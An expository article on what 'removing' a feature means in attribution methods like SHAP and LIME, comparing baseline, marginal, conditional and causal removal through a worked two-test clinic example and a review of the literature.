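# What it means to remove a feature: conditional and interventional definitions in model explanation

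## What does it mean to remove an input from a model that needs every input?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature mattered. A feature is a part of the input, such as an applicant's income, a patient's age, or a patch of pixels. Many attribution methods compute the score by removing the feature, running the model again, and recording how far the output moves. Covert, Lundberg and Lee counted 26 such methods in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). They include LIME, which fits a simple additive model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, and SHAP, a method and software package that splits the output among the features with a formula from game theory.

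Most models are functions of a fixed number of inputs and cannot produce an output unless every input has a value. A credit model that multiplies income by a coefficient, for example, cannot score an applicant whose income is missing. Leaving the field blank produces an error, and entering zero describes an applicant who earns nothing rather than one whose income is unknown. The model's output without a feature is therefore undefined until someone chooses a rule for filling the gap. Several rules are in common use, and they give different scores for the same model and the same input.

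### Kept features, removed features and the value function

Let f be the model, x = (x_1, …, x_d) the input being explained, and X a random input from the population the data come from. We split the features into a kept set S, whose observed values stay as they are, and a removed set R, which contains the rest. We write x_S for the kept values and X_R for the removed features, treated as random. The value function v(S) is the number that a given rule returns as "the output when only S is kept".

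Covert and colleagues require two things of such a rule when it extends an existing model. The result may depend on the input only through x_S, so changing the observed value of a removed feature must not affect it. When no features are removed, the result must equal f(x). These conditions are sensible but leave nearly everything open, because they do not determine what replaces the removed features.

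*InstaSHAP* (2025) names three approaches as the most popular:

- **Baseline removal:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). Each removed feature takes a fixed value from a reference input b, such as zero, the average, or grey for a pixel.
- **Marginal removal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The removed features take values from their own joint distribution, whatever the kept values happen to be. In practice one copies the removed features from a random row of the data, leaves x_S in place, runs the model, and averages over many rows.
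- **Conditional removal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The removed features take values from their distribution among cases that share the kept values. With plenty of data one could average the model's output over the matching rows; usually there are too few matches, and one has to estimate the distribution.

All three methods run the same f on complete inputs and differ only in which ones they use. Marginal removal takes the replacement values together from one row of data. This preserves the relations among the removed features but breaks their relations with the kept features, while conditional removal preserves both.

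### One model, one input, four answers

Suppose a clinic runs two tests for the same infection. Each comes back positive (1) half the time, and the two agree in 90% of patients. The results (1,1) and (0,0) therefore have probability 0.45 each, and (1,0) and (0,1) have probability 0.05 each. The model f returns 1 if both tests are positive and 0 otherwise. A patient has the result (1,1), so the output is 1. How much did the second test matter?

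With a baseline of 0, removing the second test means evaluating f(1,0) = 0, so the output falls by 1. With a baseline of 1, it means evaluating f(1,1) = 1, so the output doesn't change. Marginal removal draws the second test from all patients, half of whom test positive, so v({1}) = 0.5 and the output falls by 0.5. Conditional removal draws it only from patients whose first test is positive. The second test is positive in 0.45/0.5 = 90% of them, so v({1}) = 0.9 and the output falls by 0.1.

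The four numbers cover the whole possible range, from no importance to total importance, for the same model and the same patient. None of them is a mistake. The baseline of 0 shows what the model would do with a negative second test. The marginal figure shows what happens on average if the clinic swaps in a random patient's second result. The conditional figure measures how much the second result adds for somebody who has seen only the first. That person would already expect an output of 0.9, so the second result adds little.

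The fixed baseline is the easiest option to compute, but the meaning of zero depends on how the data are coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. An all-zeros baseline compares the person with someone of no height and no weight, and whichever gender is coded 0 becomes the reference. A baseline of averages makes the score for gender independent of the coding, but it also gives height and weight a score of zero for a person of average height and weight, however heavily the model relies on them. In the clinic example, the average input is (0.5, 0.5). No patient has these values, and "both tests are positive" has no obvious meaning for that input.

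### Sharing the output among features: the Shapley value

Removing one feature at a time from the full input can also count a joint effect twice. With a baseline of 0, removing either test lowers the output by 1, so the two scores add up to 2, though the output is only 1. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players.

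Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, give the definition in two equivalent forms. In the form with orderings, line the features up in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much v rises or falls when feature i joins those already present. The average over all orders is the Shapley value φ_i. In the form with subsets, N is the set of all d features and

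φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d subsets, so thirty features already require more than a billion values. Two features require four, and each of the two orders has weight one half:

φ_1 = ½ ( v({1}) − v(∅) ) + ½ ( v({1,2}) − v({2}) ).

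The scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅). When no inputs are kept, marginal and conditional removal both return the model's average output E[f(X)], which is 0.45 in the clinic. Both therefore divide up the difference between this patient's output and the average. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) points out that a nonzero v(∅) departs slightly from a textbook game, in which a group with no members has a value of zero.

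Here is the full calculation for the patient with two positive tests, and for another patient whose first test is positive and second negative.

| Input | Removal | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | Marginal | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| (1,1) | Conditional | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| (1,0) | Marginal | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.475 |
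| (1,0) | Conditional | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.675 |

At (1,1) the two rules disagree about what the model returns when one test is missing (0.5 against 0.9), and yet they give identical Shapley values. Rearranging the formula shows why:

φ_1 = ½ ( v({1,2}) − v(∅) ) + ½ ( v({1}) − v({2}) ).

The two rules can give different results only through the difference between v({1}) and v({2}), since the other two terms are the same under both. At (1,1) the tests are interchangeable, so the difference is zero under both rules and each test gets half of 0.55.

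At (1,0), the two tests are no longer symmetric. A negative second test makes the output 0 whatever the first test's result, so v({2}) = 0 under both rules. A positive first test raises the expected output from 0.45 to 0.5 under marginal removal and to 0.9 under conditional removal, which gives the first test a positive score. The second test gets a negative score because it lowers the expected output to 0, undoing that rise. Its score is more negative under conditional removal because a positive first test made a positive second test so likely. Under each rule, the two scores add up to −0.45.

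If the features are independent, the distribution of X_R given x_S is the same as its marginal distribution, so marginal and conditional Shapley values agree for every model and every input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this for the model x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 with three independent, normally distributed features of mean zero. At the input (1,1,1), both methods give the features scores of 1, 2 and 3.

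Mutual independence of the features is sufficient for the two value functions to agree, but not necessary. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the functions agree only when the features are mutually independent, and that the Shapley values differ in all other cases. Yet the clinic's tests are far from independent, and their Shapley values at (1,1) are exactly equal. The claim could be read as covering all inputs taken together, and the two rules do give different values at (1,0). But if a model reads only one feature, and that feature is independent of two others that are strongly correlated with each other, the value functions agree everywhere even though the features are not mutually independent. So finding that both rules give the same scores for a few inputs does not show that the features are unrelated.

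*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the marginal Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values obtained by using each row of the data in turn as a fixed baseline. At (1,0), for example, the baselines (0,0) and (1,0) give the scores (0, 0), the baseline (1,1) gives (0, −1), and the baseline (0,1) gives (0.5, −0.5). Weighted by how often each baseline occurs, these scores average to (0.025, −0.475), as in the table. Marginal removal therefore replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of a population to draw baselines from. A clinic that used only healthy patients as its background data would get different scores.

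The Shapley value is the only way of sharing that meets a short list of fairness conditions, or axioms, and people often recommend it for that reason. But this uniqueness holds only for a given game v. Turning a model into a game is a separate, non-trivial step, as Chen and colleagues note, and each row of the table above is the Shapley value of a different game.

### Conflicting labels

Anybody who reads further in this literature will find the same rule under several names and, worse, the same name on several rules.

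"Interventional" is the most confusing term. It comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, in which do(X_S = x_S) means setting quantities to certain values from outside, rather than observing those values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used this distinction to argue that dropping a feature calls for an unconditional expectation. Setting one of a model's inputs doesn't change the others, so they keep their usual distribution, and the result is marginal removal. Since then, "interventional" has mostly meant marginal, and "observational" has meant conditional. Chen and colleagues use both terms this way, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also uses "interventional" to mean marginal.

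Other authors intervene on the real-world quantity and let the change affect the other features, which is causal removal. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) both treat marginal, conditional and interventional as three different distributions. In the clinic, intervening on the model's input and intervening on the real-world quantity give the same result, because tampering with one test does not change the other. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar case, in which two features share a common cause. The results can differ when a kept feature influences a removed one. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) uses clearer terms, with "interventional SHAP" for changes to the model's inputs and "causal Shapley values" for changes in the world.

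"Joint marginal" also has two meanings. Covert and colleagues use it for the joint distribution of the removed features, so it means the same as marginal removal as defined above. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) call that "marginal" and use "joint-marginal" for drawing each removed feature independently from its own distribution, which also destroys the relations among the removed features. With both tests removed, independent draws make both positive a quarter of the time, so v(∅) is 0.25 instead of 0.45, and each test's score at (1,1) is 0.375 instead of 0.275.

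Some papers also mix up the two definitions, which SHAP's history makes easy to do. Lundberg and Lee defined the method in 2017 with a conditional expectation but in practice approximated it with a marginal one, so they are cited for both. Chen and colleagues list them under observational, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* cites them for the interventional value function. A paper reprinted in Ferrara's 2026 thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, contains a mix-up that is harder to excuse. One of its appendices gives both formulas correctly, but the discussion two appendices later lists Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues under interventional, and Sundararajan and Najmi, along with Datta and colleagues, under observational. Chen and colleagues classify all four papers the opposite way.

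*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) names the right authors but swaps the properties of the two methods, stating that conditional SHAP values credit only the features relevant to the model's behaviour. Suppose the clinic's model instead returns the first test's result and ignores the second. At (1,1), marginal removal gives the scores (0.5, 0) and conditional removal gives (0.3, 0.2), so conditional removal credits a test the model doesn't use.

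| Rule | Where the removed values come from | Other labels in use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fixed reference input | Single-reference, fixed baseline |
| Marginal | The joint distribution of the removed features | Interventional, unconditional, random baseline, joint marginal |
| Product of marginals | Each removed feature's own distribution, drawn independently | Joint-marginal |
| Conditional | Their distribution given the kept values | Observational, conditional expectations Shapley (CES) |
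| Causal | Their distribution after setting the kept features in the real world | Interventional |

When a paper's label for its removal method is unclear, the formula usually shows which method it uses. A bar followed by X_S = x_S inside the expectation means conditional removal, and an expectation over X_R with no bar means marginal removal. If the formula contains a "do", the reader also has to check whether it sets the model's inputs or the real-world quantities those inputs measure.

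## How do existing explanation methods remove features?

Covert and colleagues described 26 published methods in terms of three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. Baseline, marginal and conditional removal are three of the options they list for the first choice. Any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary, so two methods with different names and histories may differ in only one of the three choices.

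### The three choices

The removal rule gives F(x_S), the model's output when it has only the features in S. The behaviour is the quantity calculated from that output, called the value function v(S). The summary reduces the 2^d values of v to a few numbers or a short list of features.

Most of the methods take the prediction itself as the behaviour, so v(S) = F(x_S), as in the clinic example. Others use v(S) = −ℓ(F(x_S), y), where y is the correct answer and ℓ is a loss function that measures the size of the error. Suppose the patient with two positive tests is not infected, so y = 0, and the loss is the squared error. Under marginal removal, removing the second test lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 and the loss from 1 to 0.25. The test scores +0.5 if we explain the prediction and −0.75 if we explain the loss, because it raised the output when the correct answer was 0. Averaging the loss over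 a dataset gives a global score for how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature.

The simplest summary is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the change in v when feature i is removed from the full input. Another is v({i}) − v(∅), the change when feature i is added to the empty set. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value from the study of voting power, gives every subset the same weight. Some methods return a set of features instead of scores, such as the smallest set that keeps the output above a threshold.

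One can make the three choices independently, but their effects are not independent. Here is the score of the second test for the clinic patient with two positive results, with the prediction as the behaviour:

| Removal rule | Remove one test from the full input | Add one test to the empty input | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Product of marginals | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
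| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Conditional | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

Switching from marginal to conditional removal divides the score in the first column by five and multiplies the score in the second by nine, but it does not change the Shapley value, as the previous section showed. How much the removal rule matters therefore depends partly on the summary used.

### What counts as removing a feature

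Covert and colleagues define a *subset function* as a function F(x, S) of an input and a set of features that meets an invariance condition:

F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever x_S = x′_S.

A *subset extension* of a model f is a subset function that also satisfies F(x, N) = f(x) for every x. This definition formalizes the two requirements from the previous section. The invariance condition can be tested by applying the rule to two inputs that agree on the kept features and differ on the removed ones. If the results differ, the rule is still using information about the removed features.

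### The catalogue of removal rules

The table covers nearly all the rules that Covert and colleagues found. In the formulas, b is a reference input and R is the set of removed features, as before.

| Rule | Output with only S kept | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | f(x_S, 0) | Occlusion, RISE |
| Default values | f(x_S, b_R) | LIME for images |
| Blurring | f(x_S, blurred x_R) | Meaningful Perturbations |
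| Generative fill | f(x_S, z_R), with z_R drawn from a generative model given x_S | FIDO-CA |
| Uniform | E[f(x_S, U_R)], with each U_i uniform over the feature's range | IME (2010 version) |
| Product of marginals | E[f(x_S, X_R)], with each removed feature drawn separately | QII |
| Joint marginal | E[f(x_S, X_R)], with the removed features drawn together | KernelSHAP, permutation tests |
| Replacement distributions | E[f(x_S, Z_R)], with each Z_i drawn from a distribution that depends on x_i | LIME for tables |
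| Conditional | E[f(X)] given X_S = x_S | SHAP as first defined, SAGE |
| Tree paths | Average over the branches of a decision tree | TreeSHAP |
| Surrogate | g(x_S), where g is a second model trained to imitate f | L2X, REAL-X |
| Missingness during training | f(x_S, 0), where f has learned that 0 means missing | INVASE |
| Separate models | f_S(x_S), a different model for each S | IME (2009 version), feature ablation |

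Replacing a feature with zero or another default value is baseline removal. Occlusion slides a blank patch across an image and records the prediction at each position, while RISE repeatedly blanks out random parts of the image. LIME fills removed image regions with a chosen value such as grey.

The uniform rule needs only the range of each feature, so it is easy to apply but often produces unrealistic values. If incomes in the data run from zero to ten million, the replacement incomes average five million, even if most real incomes are far lower. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) draws from values that occur in the data, but it draws separately for each removed feature. When it removes both height and weight, it may pair one person's height with another person's weight. Joint marginal removal avoids this by taking all the replacement values from the same person, though they can still be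 inconsistent with the kept values. A permutation test applies joint marginal removal to one feature at a time by shuffling that feature's column and measuring how much worse the model performs.

Several other methods in the table approximate conditional removal, because nobody has the exact distribution it requires. FIDO-CA uses a generative image model to fill in the missing region, and a single fill is a one-sample estimate of the conditional expectation. A surrogate learns to predict f's output from partial inputs, which avoids modeling the missing values.

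INVASE and occlusion both use the formula f(x_S, 0), but with different models. A model trained only on complete inputs treats a zero as the feature's actual value. An INVASE model is trained on inputs where zeros also replace removed features, so it can learn to treat zeros as missing values.

The separate-models method trains a new model for each set of features and uses it to predict from those features. This meets the definition of a subset extension because the model for the full set is f, but the outputs for all other sets do not depend on f. If f has learned an odd rule that the models with fewer features did not, the rule affects v(N) but not v(S) for any smaller S.

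The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for decision trees, in effect uses its own definition of removal. When the tree splits on a removed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of the data that went that way. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation to conditional removal. In the clinic example, suppose the tree splits on the first test and then, if that is positive, on the second. Removing the second test gives 0.9, which matches conditional removal, because 90% of the patients who reached that split tested positive. Removing the first test gives 0.5, which matches marginal removal, because half of all patients went each way at the top of the tree. Removing both gives 0.45, and the Shapley values at (1,1) are 0.475 for the first test and 0.075 for the second. If the tree split on the second test first, it would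 compute the same function, but the two Shapley values would be swapped.

### Two rules that leave information behind

Blurring fails the invariance test because the blurred patch is computed from the pixels it is meant to remove. Two photographs might be identical except in one region, which shows pale sky in one and a dark mountain in the other. After blurring, that region is a pale smudge in the first and a dark smudge in the second, so the model's outputs can differ even though the kept pixels are the same. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring does not remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. It does remove fine detail, and one could defend a blur-based score as a measure of how much the model relies on that detail.

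LIME's rule for tabular data fails because the replacement can reveal the value it replaced. When LIME removes a feature with a limited number of possible values, it draws a replacement from the values *other than* the observed one. In the clinic each test has only two results, so removing a test flips its result, and anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. If the second test is removed for patients (1,1) and (1,0), the first patient's input becomes (1,0) and the output is 0, while the second patient's input becomes (1,1) and the output is 1. The outputs are as far apart as they can be, even though both patients have the same result on the test that was kept.

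For continuous features, LIME by default sorts the values into bins, picks a bin other than the original value's, and draws a replacement from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at that bin's edges. The replacement leaks less information about the original value when there are many bins or categories, because ruling out one of fifty reveals little, but it always leaks some. Covert and colleagues conclude that blurring and LIME's tabular rule do not fully remove features. LIME's rule measures the effect of changing a feature to something else. That effect is worth measuring, but it shouldn't be labeled "the output without this feature".

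### Changing only the removal rule

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), the shorter first version of the framework, lists several pairs of methods that differ in only one of the three choices. One pair is Occlusion and PredDiff (prediction difference analysis), which both explain an individual prediction by removing one patch at a time and recording the change in the output. Occlusion fills the patch with zeros, while PredDiff averages the output over plausible contents for the patch, which in practice it draws from a distribution given the bordering pixels. Apart from sampling error, any difference between the two heat maps comes from how the methods fill the patch.

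In the clinic, the same switch changes the second test's score from 1 to 0.1. Setting a positive test to zero gives the patient conflicting results, which only 5% of the clinic's patients have, and the score then depends entirely on the model's output for such patients.

Five of the Shapley-based methods form another such group: the 2010 version of IME, QII, SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP. All five explain the prediction and use the Shapley value to divide it among the features, so they differ only in how they remove features.

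### Eighty combinations on real data

The 26 methods leave most cells empty in a grid with removal rules as rows and summaries as columns. Covert and colleagues filled in a good part of this grid and compared the results, running 80 combinations, 68 of them new, across three datasets. They explained one model behaviour per dataset: the predicted probability that a person earns more than $50,000 for census records, the loss on a single image for handwritten digits, and the loss over the whole dataset for breast cancer. They paired five summaries with five removal rules: default values, uniform, product of marginals, joint marginal, and a surrogate to approximate conditional removal. Because the census data have only 12 features, they could also train a separate model for each of the 4,096 feature subsets.

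On the census data, they used each method to explain predictions for 256 people, then measured the average distance between explanations that differed only in the removal rule. Default values and uniform sampling produced very different scores from all the other rules. The remaining rules produced fairly similar scores, and the scores from product of marginals and joint marginal were almost identical.

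Covert and colleagues suggest that the two rules agree here because the features depend on each other only weakly or because the model does not pick up the dependence. The second explanation covers every model that simply adds up separate effects of its features. For such a model, the two rules give identical outputs however strongly the features are correlated, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each part. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that conditional removal would give the same output. If a clinic model returns the sum of the two tests and only a positive first test is kept, both rules give 1.5, but conditional removal gives 1.9.

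The choice of summary could matter at least as much as the removal rule. RISE's summary, the average output over subsets that contain the feature, differed most from the others. This is expected, because it never subtracts the output without the feature. For the clinic patient, it gives each test 0.75 under marginal removal and 0.95 under conditional removal, and most of each score reflects the overall level of the output.

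Covert and colleagues then used the separately trained models as the best available proxy for conditional removal and checked which of the rules that need less computation came closest. The surrogate did best on average, though it occasionally made large errors. Default values and uniform sampling were usually far from the proxy. This comparison ranks the rules by how well they approximate conditional removal, and one stated aim of the experiments was to demonstrate the advantages of conditional removal. It gives no independent reason to prefer that approach. A reader who prefers marginal removal would measure the rules against that instead and get a different ranking.

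The results of the removal rules differed much more on the digits, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related. For example, the empty space at the top of a handwritten 4 distinguishes it from a 9, so those blank pixels should count as important, and most of the methods highlighted them. The method that used zero as the default value could not, because a blank pixel is already zero and removing it changes nothing. Uniform sampling and the product of marginals often gave noisy maps.

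The surrogate combined with the Shapley value produced the map that Covert and colleagues judged most visually appealing. But when they removed one pixel at a time, the model's loss hardly changed and the map was mostly noise, because the surrogate can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours. The same effect cut the clinic score to 0.1. They remark that removing single features may be incompatible with a close approximation to conditional removal. This matters because removing single features is a far more common summary technique than adding them. They also scored the digit explanations numerically, and explanations scored better when they removed features in the same way as the metric.

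So the choice of removal rule made a modest difference among the data-based rules on the census records and a large difference on the digits. Because the experiment used one model per dataset, it cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model.

### Reporting the choice

If the rule can change the scores this much, readers can't tell what a study's scores mean unless it names the rule. Sarpong and Commey propose a remedy in their 2026 taxonomy of methods that give each feature an additive score. They describe each method by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The path and the conservation rule cover methods that remove no features, such as those that add up the model's gradients between a reference and the input, or pass the output backwards through a neural network layer by layer.

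Sarpong and Commey's formula for the marginal value function leaves open which distribution the replacements come from. It becomes baseline removal if all the weight is on one reference input, QII's rule if the draws are independent, and IME's rule if the distribution is uniform. "Marginal" or "interventional" alone is therefore an incomplete description, and their ten-item reporting checklist has separate items for the baseline or reference distribution, including the number of samples (item 3), and the value function (item 4). The checklist is a proposal that no community has ratified. In their sample report for a credit-risk model, they state that the explanation uses marginal removal with 1,000 reference rows from the training data, and they warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

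They are less careful about when the choice makes a difference. They state that the marginal and conditional value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent. The previous section gave exceptions, but the statement does hold if it means that the two functions agree for every model. If the removed features depend on the kept ones, then knowing the kept values changes the probability of some event concerning the removed features. A model that returns 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise gives the event's overall probability under marginal removal and its updated probability under conditional removal, so the two rules disagree on that model.

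The conditional and interventional rules can agree for a particular model even when the features are dependent and the model uses all of them. Suppose two features take the values (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) with equal probability. They are dependent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1, but each feature averages zero whatever the value of the other. For the model x_1 + x_2, both rules therefore give v({1}) = x_1 and v({2}) = x_2 at every input, and the Shapley values agree too. For a linear model, the rules agree if the kept values don't change the averages of the removed features that the model uses. Mutual independence is sufficient for this but not necessary.

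Sarpong and Commey's table of each method's properties contains a similar overstatement. It lists TreeSHAP as always giving identical scores to two models that compute the same function. This is true of the marginal version, but the two clinic trees above are a counterexample for the path-dependent version, which the taxonomy also describes.

Sarpong and Commey also state as a principle that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only to the extent that the methods share these choices. They recommend checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing value functions and baselines, then measuring approximation error, and only then reporting a real disagreement. The procedure is sensible and would clear up many apparent conflicts, but the principle goes a little too far. When two *known* rules disagree, as with 0.5 and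 0.1 for the second test, we can learn from the gap that the model responds to the second test and that the first test largely predicts the second.

None of the checklist's ten items covers how a study estimated the conditional distribution. In the census experiment, the surrogate and the separately trained models were both meant to approximate conditional removal, but their scores differed, sometimes by a lot. Two studies could therefore both write "conditional" under item 4 and report different numbers.

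## Why might removal mean conditioning on what is kept?

Most classifiers learn to estimate a probability. Suppose the clinic's model estimates the chance that a patient is infected, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A doctor who trusts the model and has seen only a positive first test has to put the chance of infection at 0.9, the figure from conditional removal. The marginal figure, 0.5, would contradict what she knows about how often the tests agree.

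### The consistency theorem

Covert and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. A classification model approximates p(Y | X = x), where Y is the outcome it predicts, and a regression model approximates the average outcome E[Y | X = x]. They propose treating F(x_S), the output when only the features in S are kept, as an estimate of Y from those features alone. The estimates are *consistent* with a data distribution q(X) if together they obey two laws of probability: the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, and P(A | B) = P(A, B)/P(B). The distribution q(X) may be the real p(X) or an invented one.

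Their Proposition 6 covers models that estimate the probability of a discrete outcome, and Proposition 7 covers models that estimate an expected value. Both state that, for a given f and q, exactly one subset extension is consistent:

F(x_S) = E_q[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ].

When q is the real distribution, this is conditional removal.

The proof is short. To find the probability of an outcome y from x_S alone, we add up the cases for every possible value of the removed features:

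q(y | x_S) = Σ over x_R of q(y, x_R | x_S) = Σ over x_R of q(y | x_S, x_R) · q(x_R | x_S).

In the last sum, q(y | x_S, x_R) is the estimate from a complete input, and we assumed that this equals f(x_S, x_R). The sum is therefore the average of f over the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones. For regression, the same step is the law of total expectation, E[Y | X_S] = E[ E[Y | X] | X_S ], with f in place of the inner expectation. The rest of the proof shows that removing features in two stages gives the same result as removing them all at once.

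Marginal removal fails that check in the clinic. If we keep only the first test, the output is 0.5 when it is positive and 0 when it is negative, which averages 0.25. But if we remove both tests, the output is 0.45. No single distribution of test results, even an invented one, could produce all these outputs. It would have to give (1,1) a probability of 0.45 to match the output with both tests removed, and give (1,0) and (0,1) 0.45 each to match the outputs of 0.5 when one positive test is kept. Those probabilities add up to 1.35, which is more than 1. With conditional removal, keeping only the first test gives 0.9 when it is positive and 0 when it is negative, which averages 0.45 as it should.

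The next table sorts the removal rules by the distribution they are consistent with, following Covert and colleagues.

| Removal rule | Consistent with |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The real distribution |
| Generative fill, surrogate, missingness during training, separate models | The real distribution, if the trained models are optimal |
| Marginal | The real distribution, if the features are independent |
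| Product of marginals | An artificial distribution with the same individual features, all independent |
| Uniform | An artificial distribution with independent, uniform features |
| Zeros and default values | An artificial distribution in which every case equals the reference input |
| Tree paths, extending neighbouring pixels into the gap | No distribution |
| Blurring, LIME for tables | No distribution, because they are not subset functions |

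The condition in the second row means different things for different rules. A surrogate can approximate conditional removal even if f is a poor model. Separately trained models learn from the true outcomes, so they match conditional removal only if f is also optimal.

Replacing removed features with zeros or default values is consistent with the laws of probability, but only technically. It corresponds to a population in which every member is identical to the reference input. No one in that population has the kept values unless they match the reference. When they don't match, computing the conditional probability means dividing by zero, so the laws of probability don't constrain the answer.

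The theorem gives one rule for each distribution, so it doesn't determine which distribution to use. Choosing the real distribution is a further step, which Covert and colleagues call natural. QII's product of marginals also meets the theorem's condition, but it gives the doctor the right answer only if her two tests are unrelated.

### Scores as amounts of information

Conditional removal also gives the scores a meaning in information theory. Suppose we explain the model's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and let v(S) be minus the average loss over a dataset. Suppose too that f is optimal, meaning that f(x) equals p(Y | X = x) exactly. Conditional removal then turns F(x_S) into p(Y | X_S = x_S), and

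v(S) = −H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S) − H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures how uncertain the outcome is, and H(Y | X_S) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the kept features. The mutual information I(Y; X_S) is the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | X_S). Since H(Y) is the same for every S, it cancels when we compare the mutual information of two sets of features.

For example, suppose the patients with two positive tests are infected and nobody else is, which makes the clinic's model optimal. Before any test, the uncertainty about infection is 0.99 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first test removes 0.76 bits and the second removes the remaining 0.23. Under marginal removal, adding the first test raises v by only 0.49 bits, because the rule predicts infection with probability 0.5 for patients with a positive first test, when 90% of them are infected,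 and the log loss penalises the mismatch. In general, a rule's v(S) is lower than the conditional v(S) by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the rule's probabilities are from the true ones.

Covert and colleagues interpret v(S) similarly for the other behaviours in their framework. If we explain the prediction itself, v(S) is p(y | x_S), the true probability of the chosen class given the kept features. If we explain the loss on a single case, v(S) measures how much less surprising the correct answer becomes once we know x_S.

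All these statements about Y require an optimal model, which nobody has in practice, so they describe the scores only approximately. We don't need an optimal model if we measure the loss against the model's own output instead of the correct answer. Let Z be a label drawn at random according to the probabilities in f(X). With conditional removal, minus the average log loss equals I(Z; X_S) up to a constant, however bad f is. If infection had nothing to do with either test, I(Z; X_1) would still be 0.76 bits even though I(Y; X_1) would be zero, because the first test would still largely predict the model's output.

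*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) builds on this idea in SAGE, a method that scores how much each feature contributes to a model's predictive power over a whole dataset. *iSAGE* (2023) points out that SAGE's definition uses conditional removal, but its algorithm approximates this with marginal removal. When features are dependent, the algorithm's scores may therefore differ from the amounts of information in the definition.

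Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested the link between conditional scores and predictive power on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD from yes-or-no answers about ten other drugs. The forest was right for 82.2% of new cases. Because there were so few possible answers, they could remove features conditionally by directly picking people whose kept answers matched. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 sets of features and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. These values agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest, while the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal values.

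This result supports the information-theoretic reading, but it also shows a drawback of that reading. If we can discard the original forest, train new ones and get the same scores, the scores reflect the data at least as much as the forest.

### The best guess at the model's output

Conditional removal can also be justified without treating the model as a probability estimate. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the idea that v(S) should resemble f(x) when we know only x_S. The conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error of any prediction of f(x) from x_S. They allow that another summary, such as the conditional median, might also be appropriate.

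KernelSHAP approximates the conditional expectation with marginal removal, and Aas and colleagues warn that its explanations may be very wrong when features are dependent, even for a linear model. For example, if a clinic model adds up the two tests, a patient with the result (1,0) gets test scores of 0.5 and −0.5 under marginal removal, but 0.9 and −0.9 under conditional removal. "Wrong" here means far from the conditional values, so the warning is persuasive only to someone who already accepts the conditional definition.

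Frye and colleagues measured how accurately marginal removal estimates a model's output on the full input. On handwritten digits, its mean squared error was 0.0448, compared with 0.0121 for a surrogate that approximates conditional removal. On abalone measurements, the errors were 0.0647 and 0.0200. Exact conditional removal minimises this error by definition, but these results show that marginal removal's error can be much larger.

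### Inputs that the data never contain

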